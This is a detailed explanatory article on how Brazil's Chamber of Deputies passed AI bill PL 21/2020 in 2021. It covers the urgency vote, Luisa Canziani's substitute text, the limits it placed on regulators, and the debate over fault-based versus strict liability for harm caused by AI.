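# How Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed the AI bill PL 21/2020: the urgency vote, Luisa Canziani's substitute and the vote of September 2021

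## Bismarck's bill and the urgency vote of July 2021

Eduardo Bismarck, a member of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, introduced bill PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020 to give the country a general law on artificial intelligence. Luisa Canziani, the deputy assigned to report on the bill, replaced its text with her own. The Chamber passed her version by 413 votes to 15 on 29 September 2021, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

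Brazil's Congress consists of a lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, which has 513 members, and an upper house, the Senate. A bill that starts in the Chamber also needs the Senate's approval before it can go to the president for signature.

Most of the work on a bill normally happens before the full Chamber votes. According to *Dinâmica da Tramitação Legislativa* (Borges, 2024), a University of Brasília thesis on the Chamber's procedure, the Chamber's governing board sends a new bill to the standing committees whose subjects it touches. Every bill also goes to the Committee on Constitution, Justice and Citizenship, which checks that it is lawful, and a bill with budget implications goes to the finance committee as well. Committees can hold public hearings, which are the usual way for people outside Congress to speak on a bill. They can also decide many bills without a vote of the full Chamber.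 In 2021 they approved 114 bills that way, while the full Chamber approved 122, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Matérias Apreciadas pelo Plenário* (2021).

In each committee one deputy, the rapporteur, studies the bill and writes an opinion on it. A rapporteur who wants deep changes can offer a substitute, a new text that replaces the whole bill. The bill keeps its number and its author's name, so people can easily criticize the wrong version of PL 21/2020.

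### Bismarck's original text

Bismarck, of the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), based the bill's sixteen articles on the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issued principles for responsible AI in the first half of 2019. Brazil is not a member but was one of the 42 countries that signed them. *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, an article-by-article reading by the labour judge Oscar Krost, notes that Bismarck cited the principles in his written justification for the bill.

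The bill's definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's. The bill defines it as a system based on a computational process that can, for a set of objectives defined by people, make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence real or virtual environments (Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves, *Inteligência artificial*, 2020). The OECD definition, which a government official read out in a Senate debate in July 2021, is almost the same, but has "machine-based" where Bismarck wrote of a computational process (Senado Federal, *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2021).

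Article 6 set out six principles, close to the OECD's five. AI should aim to benefit people and the planet. It should respect human dignity, privacy and labour rights, and nobody should use it to discriminate. It should be transparent and explainable, within the limits of trade secrecy, and it should be secure. Those responsible for it should be able to show that they follow the rules.

Articles 7 and 8 set out rights for people affected by AI systems, directly or indirectly. They could ask which institution was responsible for a system, what criteria and procedures it followed where these worked against them, and how it used sensitive personal data. Someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm could have asked what had counted against them, though the bank could have withheld part of the answer as a trade secret. Article 8 let people defend their interests in court, individually or as a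 group. Bismarck did not change the existing right under Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, to ask for a review of fully automated decisions.

Article 9 placed six duties on "AI agents", Bismarck's term for the people, companies and public bodies that develop or operate a system. They had to disclose who was responsible for setting up the system, supply the information due under article 7, and ensure that the system's data complied with the LGPD. They could deploy a system only after a proper assessment of its objectives, benefits and risks, and the agents responsible for setting it up had to shut it down if human control became impossible. Agents also had to answer for the system's decisions, as the law provided, and protect it continuously against cyberattack.

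Most of the remaining articles concerned government's role in investment, training and the use of AI in public services. Article 13 allowed public authorities to ask agents to publish impact reports describing a system's life cycle and the measures against its risks. Krost also noted that article 10 gave government, business, civil society and academics a part in governing AI but did not include workers.

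Bismarck's bill set no penalty for breaking these rules. The judiciary research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution, assembled a group of judges, lawyers and computer scientists to examine the bill. In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, Salomão, Leme and colleagues contrast the lack of penalties with the European Commission's proposed AI regulation of April 2021, which included fines of up to 30 million euros or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

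Salomão and colleagues insisted that the sixteen articles of Bismarck's bill would be binding law, citing the duties in article 9 as real commands. Krost feared that such abstract rules might end up as only a recommendation. The two readings are closer than they sound. If a duty carries no penalty, a person harmed by a breach can still invoke it in court, but a public authority has little means of enforcing it. Both readings concern Bismarck's text and may not apply to Canziani's substitute.

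The bill reached the Chamber's Committee on Science and Technology, Communication and Informatics on 12 February 2020. Canziani, of the Brazilian Labour Party (PTB), became its rapporteur in that committee. By July 2021 the Chamber had four AI bills pending and the Senate three, and the Chamber had joined related proposals to Bismarck's so that they would move together. The bill had been in committee for almost seventeen months, and Canziani was still working on the text.

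### How urgency works

Article 155 of the Chamber's standing orders lets bills bypass the committees. Deputies call this procedure *urgência urgentíssima*, roughly "most urgent urgency", and it is officially meant for matters of pressing national interest.

The procedure starts with a request, which needs the backing of an absolute majority of the Chamber, 257 deputies, or of party leaders who represent that many, so a handful of leaders can be enough. The full Chamber then votes on the request, which again needs an absolute majority to pass, as the news site Congresso em Foco explains in *Deputados aprovam mudanças no regimento que reduz tempo de fala*. This vote decides only how the Chamber will handle the bill. If the request passes, Borges writes, the bill goes on the agenda of the next voting sitting, which may be the same day.

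Once deputies approve urgency, a bill can skip the committees. In October 2022, for instance, they voted 295 to 120 for urgency on a bill to criminalise polling firms whose forecasts differed from the election result. That bill could then go straight to a vote without passing through any committee, according to Congresso em Foco's *Confira como votou cada deputado no projeto do PL que criminaliza pesquisas*.

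The standing orders still require an opinion. If a committee has not given one, the Chamber's president names a deputy to deliver it on the floor in the committee's name, and that deputy can present a substitute at the same time. The committee itself does not debate or vote on the opinion, and other deputies may have very little time to read the text before voting.

Bills under urgency had also become harder to delay. In May 2021 the Chamber used the urgency procedure to change its standing orders, so that approving urgency would rule out motions to postpone the vote in the same sitting. Such motions are one of the few ways a minority can slow a bill down. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova urgência de PL que reduz tempo de fala* reports that Talíria Petrone, a deputy of the left-wing Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL), called the plan a gag on the opposition.

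This route was not very unusual for a bill. Borges counted the urgency requests that the Chamber approved in selected months and found 17 in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when emergency measures filled the agenda. There were only 12 in April 2024, but March and May of 2024 each had more than the same month of 2020, so the Chamber was still approving urgency requests often after the emergency had ended. For 2021, the Câmara dos Deputados groups urgency requests with amendments and procedural motions in a class of 1,085 "other matters". All 138 of that year's voting sittings used the remote system the Chamber had set up for the pandemic.

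Arthur Lira, who became the Chamber's president in February 2021, later said that many urgency requests pass with no commitment to the merits of the bill (O Jacaré, *Mudanças nas leis do aborto e liberação de armas e drogas*, 2024). Lira was defending the Chamber's contentious decision, just taken, to approve urgency for a bill that equated abortion after 22 weeks with homicide, so the remark deserves some skepticism. But it fits the procedure, and it is a reason not to read the July 2021 vote as a verdict on Bismarck's sixteen articles.

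### The sitting of 6 July 2021

The urgency request on PL 21/2020 came up near the start of a remote sitting on 6 July 2021. Five deputies spoke on it, according to the official summary, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021). They were Bohn Gass and Henrique Fontana of the Workers' Party (PT), Vicentinho Júnior of the Liberal Party (PL), Wolney Queiroz of Bismarck's own PDT, and Petrone of PSOL. Each spoke briefly to tell their party's members how to vote. The summary gives the subject of each statement but not the party's position, so it doesn't show who supported or opposed urgency.

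Some of the speaking time went to subjects other than AI. Vicentinho Júnior congratulated a mayor on vaccinating everyone over 18, and Fontana called for the impeachment of President Jair Bolsonaro.

The Chamber took up at least three more urgency requests that day, and the AI bill drew the fewest speakers of the four:

| Urgency request | Deputies listed as speaking |
|---|---|
| PL 21/2020, artificial intelligence | 5 |
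| PL 2336/2021, general rules on sport | 8 |
| Draft Resolution 9/2021, a prize for women in science | 10 |
| PL 2112/2021, Covid-19 vaccine priority for pregnant women and others | 12 |

Canziani spoke on the vaccine request, but neither she nor Bismarck is among the five speakers listed for the AI request. Such a short list can mean broad agreement or that few deputies had thought about the subject. The prize for women in science hardly seems a national matter that cannot wait, which suggests that the Chamber applied its own test loosely.

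Petrone also asked the Chamber's presidency to publish the agenda with proper notice. When a bill can come to the floor without a committee stage, the published agenda may be the only warning that deputies and outside groups get.

On 6 July the Chamber approved only the urgency request. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill 21/2020 to House of Representatives*, an entry in an online policy tracker, lists the bill itself as approved by the Chamber that day and then passed on 29 September. The July approval is a mistake, since on 16 July the senator chairing the Senate's debate on AI still described PL 21/2020 as moving through the Chamber under urgency.

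### The argument over speed

The FGV researchers objected to the urgency within weeks, in a note that cites material they consulted on 22 July. Salomão and colleagues had no doubt that Brazil needed rules on AI, and they redrafted several of the bill's definitions. But they argued that urgency was incompatible with the public debate across disciplines and sectors that such a law required, when there was not yet even a minimal consensus on the subject. They wanted more hearings, new public consultations and a dedicated working group.

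Their main comparison was with Europe. The European Commission received 1,215 contributions before it published its proposal: 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society groups, 152 from academic and research institutions, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. The European Parliament and the member states started on the text only after that. Fábio Cozman, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Center at the University of São Paulo, told a Chamber hearing on 8 July that the European Union expected to spend another two or three years on it.

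The comparison is partly fair, but the Commission was proposing detailed obligations backed by heavy fines, while Bismarck was proposing principles and a short list of duties. A lighter law can reasonably take less time. A stronger objection to urgency was that nobody yet knew which text the Chamber would vote on. Comments on Bismarck's articles, including the FGV's, might be out of date by the time Canziani presented a substitute.

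Supporters made their case at the same hearing, two days after the vote. The software industry association ABES republished the Chamber news agency's report on it. Loren Spíndola, who represented ABES there, thought the text needed changes but valued the legal certainty a national framework would bring, especially as some state assemblies had begun to act on their own. Companies that sell the same software across Brazil have good reason to fear a different AI law in every state. That supports acting soon, but it is a weaker argument for skipping committees, because it isn't clear that the states would have passed many more laws during a few more months of committee work.

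Canziani gave a different reason for the urgency vote. The bill had been in committee for seventeen months, and she said the Chamber had approved urgency partly to bring the discussion to the floor and "give prominence to the agenda". She promised dialogue, listening and reflection until the text was ready for a vote.

The Senate faced a similar problem with its own AI bill, PL 872/2021, but handled it differently. On 26 May senators proposed 17 amendments that widened the bill considerably, and the Senate responded by holding a debate on 16 July with twelve invited speakers. Each speaker had five minutes for an opening statement, so it is easy to exaggerate how much deeper the Senate went. But the Senate held its debate before deciding how to proceed, whereas the Chamber voted for urgency first.

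The standing orders did not require Canziani to keep her promise. From 6 July, Lira could put the bill on the agenda for a final vote at any time, and the Chamber held that vote twelve weeks later.

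## When AI would be regulated, and by whom

The text that the Chamber passed, dated 30 September 2021, has ten articles, down from sixteen in Bismarck's bill. Canziani kept much of his vocabulary, but her firmest requirements apply to public authorities, whereas his bill set duties for the people and companies that build and run AI systems. Several of her requirements restrict when an authority may write rules for AI.

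The change is visible in article 1. Bismarck's version, which the data protection school and research association Data Privacy Brasil reprinted with comments, set out principles, rights, duties and governance instruments. The substitute, in the official text from the Câmara dos Deputados, sets out only foundations, principles and guidelines.

### What counts as AI

Article 2 keeps the core of Bismarck's definition of an AI system. Canziani added that the system can "learn to perceive and interpret the external environment". She also added an open list of techniques: machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The list follows an annex to the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 almost word for word.

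The article then excludes automation that runs only on parameters programmed in advance and cannot learn from what it receives. A payroll program or a thermostat with a fixed threshold would fall outside the law. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, written for the research institute IRIS in 2022, Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues approve of both the exclusion and the open list. The Senate had set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for the pending AI bills, and the commission was collecting comments at the time.

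The boundary is not always clear. The list of techniques includes systems based on logic, but these often apply rules that specialists wrote by hand, and many learn nothing, so the exclusion seems to remove them from the law. It is also unclear whether the law would cover a statistical model that a company fits once and then uses unchanged for years.

Silva and colleagues complained instead that Canziani's text contains only one definition, in article 2. The European proposal had 44, including separate ones for the provider, the importer and the user of a system. Bismarck's original bill had six, including one for "AI agents", the people and bodies that had duties under it. Canziani's text still refers to agents in the "development and operation chain" but doesn't define them.

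### What happened to the rights and duties

Canziani removed Bismarck's separate articles on rights and duties. She moved part of their content into article 5, which lists eight principles, and usually weakened it.

| Subject | Bismarck's bill | The adopted substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Rules out the use of AI to discriminate | Calls for mitigating the possibility of such use |
| Information on how a system works | Criteria and procedures, for people whom the system affects adversely | General criteria, where there is a potential for relevant risk to fundamental rights |
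| Checks before deployment | Agents must assess objectives, benefits and risks | No separate duty |
| Loss of human control | The agent responsible must shut the system down | No equivalent |
| Impact reports | Public authorities may ask agents to publish them | Authorities that find high risk may request information on safety measures |

Agents must still document how they manage the systems they have in use, under a principle called "responsible innovation". Another principle only recommends that they try to identify and reduce bias that breaks existing law.

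Silva and colleagues objected strongly to the wording on discrimination. They thought it conflicted with the constitution and with the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil brought into force by decree in January 2022. Existing laws against discrimination would still have applied under the substitute, but a company accused of using a biased system could have argued that the AI law itself required only mitigation.

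Silva and colleagues call the transparency rule a step back from the LGPD, but this criticism needs more qualification. Article 5 gives people a right to clear information on three points: whether they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot; who operates it; and the general criteria by which it works. The right to know the general criteria is subject to the condition in the table and the limits of trade secrecy. Besides the right to a review, article 20 of the LGPD lets people ask for clear information on the criteria and procedures behind a fully automated decision.

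However, the substitute doesn't repeal article 20 of the LGPD, and it lists harmony with that law among its foundations. A person refused a loan by a fully automated system would have kept their rights under that article. People affected by systems that use no personal data, or that only advise a human decision-maker, lost out, because Bismarck's article 7 would have covered them too.

Canziani left it to government bodies to write the duties later, under article 8. According to The Rio Times, she argued that the technology is dynamic and constantly evolving. That is a fair reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker reason to drop the duty to assess a system before using it, because that duty doesn't depend on any particular technology.

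### The conditions for a new rule

Article 6 binds public authorities whenever they regulate the use of AI. Apart from its provisions on liability, it sets five conditions.

The first and strictest is "subsidiary intervention", which lets authorities develop specific rules for AI only when these are "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with legislation already in force. An authority that discovered a new kind of harm that no existing law covered would have trouble meeting this test. Once in force, the AI law would itself be existing legislation, so the authority could argue that a rule was needed to give effect to the principles in article 5. But those principles are so soft that the argument would be doubtful.

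Second, the state must act through the body responsible for each sector and take that sector's rules into account. This requirement most clearly distinguishes the substitute from a plan for a single AI regulator.

Under the third condition, both the decision to regulate and the degree of intervention must be proportional to the "concrete risks" of each system and to their probability. The authority must always compare those risks with the system's potential social and economic benefits, and with the risks of similar systems that don't use AI. The comparison is uneven because only the risks have to be concrete. The reference to "each system" could also make it harder to justify one rule for a whole category.

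In *Sugestões para a Consulta realizada pela Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), the innovation unit of Brazil's economy ministry objected to the word "concrete" as a qualifier of "risk". It argued that a risk is only ever a probability, so in the extreme no risk would count as concrete and the provision would cover almost nothing. Neither the LGPD nor the European proposal qualified "risk" in this way. The unit also quoted the words "tangible" and "real", which are not in the adopted text, so it was probably working from an earlier draft.

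The final version kept the word "concrete", but the ministry's reading of it is too strict. Article 6 refers to the probability that concrete risks will occur, so they need not have occurred already. The English translation, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), has "specific risks", which is probably closer to the intended meaning. A regulator would have to identify a particular danger in a particular system, and general unease about AI would not be enough.

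The last two conditions are procedural. Any norm that affects the development or operation of AI must be based on evidence and follow a public consultation, preferably online and widely publicised in advance. The authority must also carry out a regulatory impact analysis, which studies the problem, the options and their likely effects. CIAPJ FGV's *Nota Técnica sobre o Substitutivo ao Projeto de Lei nº 21* (2022), from the FGV centre that had examined Bismarck's bill, praised the impact analysis and the sector approach. Silva and colleagues also welcomed the analysis as a way for civil society to take part in rule-making, but warned that it must not become an obstacle to regulation.

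Each condition is reasonable on its own, but together they make new rules slow to write and easy to challenge, while leaving things as they are requires no justification.

Article 6 also requires the administration to encourage responsible innovation through flexible regulatory techniques where risk is low. Where the administration finds high risk in a specific case, it may request information on the system's security and prevention measures, within the limits of trade secrecy. The text does not define low or high risk. The Ministério da Economia recommended spelling out all the levels, as the European proposal did, to give companies more certainty.

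### Sector regulators and federal law

Article 8 assigns the regulation of AI to "sectoral bodies and entities with technical competence", under regulations that the federal executive would issue. These bodies must monitor how the risks of AI systems are managed in their fields, establish rights, duties and responsibilities, and recognise self-regulatory institutions. Under article 4, a company's compliance with a code of conduct may count as an indication that it complies with the law.

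A sector regulator could establish rights and duties only within the conditions of article 6, although the power looks very broad. The regulator would also have to wait for the executive's regulations, for which the substitute sets no deadline. The law would take effect 90 days after publication even if the regulations were not ready.

Article 9 reserves lawmaking on AI to the federal government. To do so, it describes AI systems a second time, now as "technological representations" from the field of information technology and computer science. The constitution gives the federal government exclusive power to legislate on information technology, so by placing AI in that field, Canziani could bar the states from passing their own AI laws. This addressed the software industry's concern, raised in July, about a patchwork of state rules. States and cities could still use and promote AI, and article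 7 encourages them to.

### A bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model, trained on past loans, to estimate the chance that an applicant will default. The Central Bank, which supervises Brazil's banks, suspects that the model leads the bank to reject reliable borrowers because they live in poor neighbourhoods.

The bank's model meets the definition in article 2 because it learned from data how much weight to give each fact about an applicant. If the bank had refused everyone below a fixed income, the AI law would not apply, even if that rule harmed the same neighbourhoods.

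As the competent sector body, the Central Bank would have to monitor how the bank manages this risk. If it also wanted to make every bank test its credit models for bias once a year, it would first have to show that the rule was absolutely necessary for compliance with existing law. It could point to consumer law, the LGPD or the principle on discrimination. The banks would reply that the authorities can already enforce those laws without a special rule for AI.

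The Central Bank would then have to estimate how many reliable applicants such models reject and how probable the harm is, and weigh that harm against the benefits, which might include cheaper loans and credit for people whom banks used to turn away. The comparison with non-AI systems could be the hardest part. If human loan officers had rejected the same neighbourhoods just as often, the models would have added no risk, and the case for a rule would be weak even if the harm was real. That makes sense if the aim is to treat AI like any other tool, but a regulator would then be judging new systems against past practice, even where that practice was unfair.

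If the rule passed these tests, the Central Bank would still need to hold a public consultation and complete an impact analysis before issuing it. Until then, if it rated the risk as low, it would have to favour flexible methods, such as a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. If it rated the risk as high, it could request information on the bank's safety measures, though the bank could withhold trade secrets.

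The substitute gives the Central Bank no power to fine the bank over a biased model or for refusing to hand over the information. It also does not provide for official approval before launch or publication of an impact study, and the Chamber rejected an amendment on such studies. The Central Bank would have to rely on banking law, which already gives it strong powers. So the substitute would do little to strengthen supervision in this example, though it would probably do little damage to it.

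### Would existing institutions be enough?

On the floor, Canziani presented the text as a selection of the best foreign practice. According to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*, she said that risk-based management came from the European Union and the concepts of AI from the OECD, and that failing to pass the bill that day would discourage investment.

Canziani's claim about the OECD is accurate, at least for the core of the definition, but her claim about Europe is much weaker. The European proposal sorted uses of AI in advance and set consequences for each group. It banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed others as high-risk, including the management of critical infrastructure and of workers and the credit scoring of individuals, and these had to pass checks and enter a public register before use. Canziani adopted the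 idea that regulation should match risk, but she left out the lists, the bans and the advance checks. PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024, does classify systems by level of risk, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports.

Article 4 of the bill lists protection against abusive market practices and violations of free competition, under the competition law of 2011, among the foundations of AI in Brazil. The bill contains no new ban on using AI for such practices, although The Rio Times wrote that it would forbid this.

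The bill's industry supporters saw these omissions as a strength. In ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*, fifteen business and technology associations defended the draft that Canziani presented on 28 September, the day before the vote. They wanted a first law that set out principles, which regulators and later laws could add to. They pointed out that AI is a much wider subject than personal data, with uses from oil prospecting to farming. They praised the draft for encouraging good practice without prior prohibitions and for leaving technical questions to sector regulators.

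The manifesto's main claim is that Brazil already has a robust system for protecting individual rights, and therefore needs neither a new authority nor specific penalties for AI. The associations added that public money was short. They had an interest in the outcome. One of them represents the credit bureaus, which would have good reason to worry about a strict rule on credit scoring.

Still, the argument is serious, and it is quite persuasive for banking, where a supervisor that knows how lending works and can already punish a bank may do better than a new agency with no experience of either. The argument is weaker where no strong regulator exists. A company that sells shops and restaurants software for screening job applicants, for example, has no supervisor equivalent to the Central Bank. Article 8 is written as if every use of AI has a competent body, and it doesn't provide for cases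 where none is obvious.

The critics mostly objected to the lack of enforcement. Data Privacy Brasil had already argued that Bismarck's original bill relied too heavily on principles and gave the state too little power to enforce them. This criticism applies even more to the substitute, which removed most of the duties and added no penalties. In 2022, CIAPJ FGV found that the text neither assigned responsibilities clearly nor set penalties for breaches. Parts of the centre's note still describe Bismarck's articles, but this finding is correct for the adopted version.

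Silva and colleagues went further and wrote that the substitute lacked any oversight mechanism and only encouraged self-regulation. That is an overstatement, since article 8 requires sector bodies to monitor how AI risks are managed. Their claim that it set no explicit, binding limit on harmful uses is better supported. They were particularly worried about police use of facial recognition, which was spreading quickly in Brazil and which they described as biased against Black people.

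The other main criticism concerned the gaps between regulators. Data Privacy Brasil did not oppose sector regulation, and quoted an August 2021 article in which Ivo Corrêa argued that AI in health, public security and aviation needs very different rules and that Brazil should avoid an all-powerful AI authority. But the group feared "institutional isolationism" among the bodies enforcing the law, and proposed a council drawn from several sectors to connect them. Article 7 of Canziani's substitute encourages "transparent and collaborative governance mechanisms" with government, business, civil society and scientists, but creates no council.

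The Ministério da Economia gave examples of how regulators might disagree. A traffic authority might judge the AI in a self-driving car safe while an environmental agency objected to the car's emissions. Consumer and competition authorities might treat the same system for unsolicited offers in opposite ways. This criticism deserves particular weight because the ministry's unit also thought detailed AI rules premature and worried about their cost. It proposed a hybrid model in which a national authority would handle strategy and policies that cut across sectors, while sector bodies would supervise companies.

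The substitute would have allowed a partial remedy. Article 8 leaves its application to regulations from the federal executive, so the government could have used them to name a coordinating body or set a procedure for resolving conflicts. But the substitute did not require either.

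## Who would pay for harm caused by AI

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for compensation whatever a regulator does. Canziani's substitute dealt with such claims in article 6, item VI, and in two paragraphs of the same article. Under item VI, public authorities were to base liability rules for AI on fault. In *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022) describe the bill's treatment of liability as central to the debate about it.

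### Brazilian law before the bill

Under fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), the injured person must prove the harm, its cause, and the defendant's intent or negligence. Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) requires proof only of the harm and its cause. A patient who sues a doctor normally has to prove negligence, but someone injured by an exploding pressure cooker can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving it.

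Brazil's Civil Code contains both kinds. The main part of article 927 requires anyone who causes harm through an unlawful act to repair it, and lawyers traditionally treat this as the fault rule. The article's sole paragraph removes the need for fault in cases specified by law, or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates risks for others. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, told a hearing of the Senate's commission of jurists on 13 May 2022 that scholars had developed this risk rule thoroughly but that courts had applied it very little (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

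The Consumer Code of 1990 makes suppliers strictly liable, except for independent professionals such as doctors. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that the product or service had no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was entirely to blame. Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a law professor and practising lawyer, told the same hearing, without giving figures, that because of this code Brazilian courts surely see more strict-liability cases than fault cases.

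Under the Constitution, public bodies and private companies that provide public services are strictly liable for harm that people acting on their behalf cause to others. But Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, pointed out that some courts, including the Superior Court of Justice, still require fault when the complaint is that the state failed to act.

### What article 6 tells rule-makers

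Canziani's substitute chose fault over strict liability, a choice Bismarck's original bill didn't make. Under the Chamber's text, rules on the liability of agents in the development and operation chain must rest on fault "unless the law provides otherwise". The rules must also take account of each agent's actual participation, the specific harms they are meant to prevent or remedy, and how agents can show compliance through reasonable efforts in line with international standards and best market practice.

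Like the other items in article 6, item VI is an instruction for writing rules and doesn't by itself decide lawsuits. Even supporters of the bill read the item more broadly. ABO2O (2022), a trade association of digital platforms, online shops and financial technology companies, told the jurists that the bill set fault-based liability for harm from AI.

Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, told the hearing that such an instruction made little sense in an ordinary law. A later law would have to turn the preference into rules, and the earlier text would then be unnecessary. Congress could also ignore the preference and choose strict liability, since one ordinary law cannot bind the next. Item VI could have guided the sector regulators' rules, but a regulator cannot change the Civil Code. The instruction would probably have mattered most to judges, as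 a sign of what Congress wanted.

Under paragraph 3, an agent whose AI system harms a consumer is liable regardless of fault, up to the limit of its "actual participation" in the harmful event and in accordance with the Consumer Code. Paragraph 4 repeats the constitutional rule for public bodies and public-service providers, under which those that pay for harm can recover the money from an individual who acted with intent or negligence. Paragraph 4 also uses the word "agents", but for people who act for the public body or provider, such as city officials.

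### One faulty model in three settings

Suppose a software company sells a model that scores how reliable people are with money. A record-matching error links a woman to the unpaid debts of someone with the same name, so the model gives her a very low score. Because of that score, her bank raises the interest on her loan, a private employer rejects her job application, and the city turns down her claim for a housing benefit.

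| Defendant | Likely rule under the substitute | What she must prove | Main lines of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Strict liability (paragraph 3 and the Consumer Code) | Harm, and its link to the bank's service | The service had no defect, someone else was entirely to blame, or the bank played only a small part |
| Private employer | Fault, unless a court applies the risk rule | Harm, its link to the rejection, and intent or negligence | The employer made reasonable efforts in line with market practice |
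| City | Strict liability (paragraph 4 and the Constitution) | Harm, and its link to the city's decision | The decision did not cause the harm |

Her case against the employer is the hardest. She might have to show that the employer had ignored earlier complaints about mistaken identity or had never checked the scores. If she sued the software company, she would need evidence about how it built and tested the model, and the company would probably object that this information was a trade secret.

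She could try to avoid the fault rule by arguing that automated screening of job applicants is risky by nature. Rosenvald suggested another route, based on the Civil Code rule that makes employers liable for harm their employees cause at work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. He thought a court could apply that rule to an algorithm that takes over an employee's task.

In a claim against the city, she wouldn't need to prove fault if she challenged the refusal itself. If she instead complained that officials had failed to check the score, a court might treat this as a failure to act and require her to prove negligence. Paragraph 4 would probably not help her against the software company, because selling a model to a city is not the same as providing a public service.

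### Would the risk rule survive?

Schreiber argued that if either fault-based or strict liability took priority in Brazilian law, it was strict liability, at least for activities with more than ordinary risk, and that AI would be among them. Rosenvald objected to ranking the two at all, because he saw the main part of article 927 and its sole paragraph as separate grounds for liability, with neither an exception to the other. According to Polla (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, most Brazilian scholars lean towards strict liability for AI but disagree about its legal basis. These scholars had reason to worry that a new law favouring fault-based liability would displace the existing rule on risky activities.

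The words "unless the law provides otherwise" remove much of this worry, because the sole paragraph of article 927 is a law that provides otherwise. The substitute would therefore not have repealed the risk rule. ABO2O relied on the phrase to deny that the clause would let companies escape liability. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, who opposed the clause, also thought that any contrary rule could easily displace the preference for fault, and they criticised the wording as imprecise for that reason.

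The bill could still have weakened the risk rule in article 927 of the Civil Code. The Code doesn't list risky activities, so a judge has to decide whether a particular use of AI is one. A company could argue that Congress had already settled the matter by making fault the norm for AI. It could add that article 6 of the bill has special paragraphs for consumers and public services but none for risky activities. It could also point out that article 4 names five laws with which the AI law should be in harmony, including the Consumer Code and the LGPD, but leaves out the Civil Code. A judge could reject all these arguments, but courts were already reluctant to use the risk rule, and the bill would have given them another reason to avoid it. An express reference to article 927 would have removed most of the doubt.

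### The limit on what consumers could recover

Paragraph 3 raises a different problem because it could limit each agent's liability to its "actual participation". Under the Consumer Code, the suppliers responsible for a harm are generally jointly liable, so the consumer can claim the full amount from one of them, which then recovers the others' shares. Under paragraph 3's limit, the bank in the example could say that the software company caused most of the harm, and the woman would have to pursue a company she may never have heard of.

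Rosenvald told the hearing that when it is unclear whether an AI system's designer, trainer or seller is responsible, strict and joint liability lets the victim be compensated first and leaves the companies to argue about fault. The European Parliament recommended something similar in October 2020, as Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto describe. If a system had several operators, the victim could choose which one to sue, and that operator could recover from the others only after compensating the victim in full.

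Paragraph 3 also requires compliance with the Consumer Code, so a court could decide that the limit affected only how companies divide the cost among themselves. That reading would be sensible, but it isn't explicit in the paragraph, and a bank's lawyers would argue against it. The law firm TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) saw no conflict with the code and wanted only to add explicit defences, such as that the consumer alone was at fault.

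### Proof, control and incentives

Mulholland's main objection to item VI was that, to prove their case, victims would have to identify negligent conduct by the developer, although an opaque system may hide the reasons for its decision. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto added that victims may not know whom to accuse, because designers, programmers, operators and users can all affect a system and the text does not define "agents".

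This is a strong objection in the job applicant's case, but strict liability would solve only part of the problem. She would still have to prove that the score led to her rejection, which may be just as hard as proving fault. Mulholland herself thought causation was probably the most difficult element in AI cases. The law can also keep fault as the test but make the defendant prove it was careful.

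ABO2O gave the fullest defence of fault-based liability. It argued that AI is easy to distribute and that many independent parties handle it, so each operator's share of liability should depend on how much it controlled the risk. A company that developed a general-purpose model may have no control over how an employer uses it. This is a good reason to divide the final cost according to control, but it doesn't explain why the victim should have to work out each operator's share.

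The association also claimed that companies would invest less in preventing harm if they had to pay even when they had been careful. This argument is weak, because a company that pays for every accident saves money each time it prevents one. The association's concern about innovation is more plausible, because strict liability also covers accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, and the cost of paying for those could keep a useful product off the market. ABO2O was especially worried about the development stage and wanted liability to begin only when a system was in operation.

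Mulholland answered the innovation argument by citing the Consumer Code. When it took effect, people predicted that strict liability would end the development of new products, but the opposite happened. She also thought a clear rule helps companies plan for risks. The comparison with the Consumer Code is useful but not conclusive, since products might have developed even faster under a fault rule.

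ABO2O defended fault-based liability but called the text of item VI too broad because it ignored differences between technologies and stages of development. It was open to presuming the operator's fault in some higher-risk cases, or to leaving liability out of the bill. TozziniFreire Advogados supported the clause more clearly, as a sound way to encourage AI alongside Brazil's internet law, the Consumer Code and the LGPD.

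### What the jurists heard

All four speakers on liability at the May 2022 hearing opposed the clause, but their agreement is weak evidence of opinion outside the field of civil liability.

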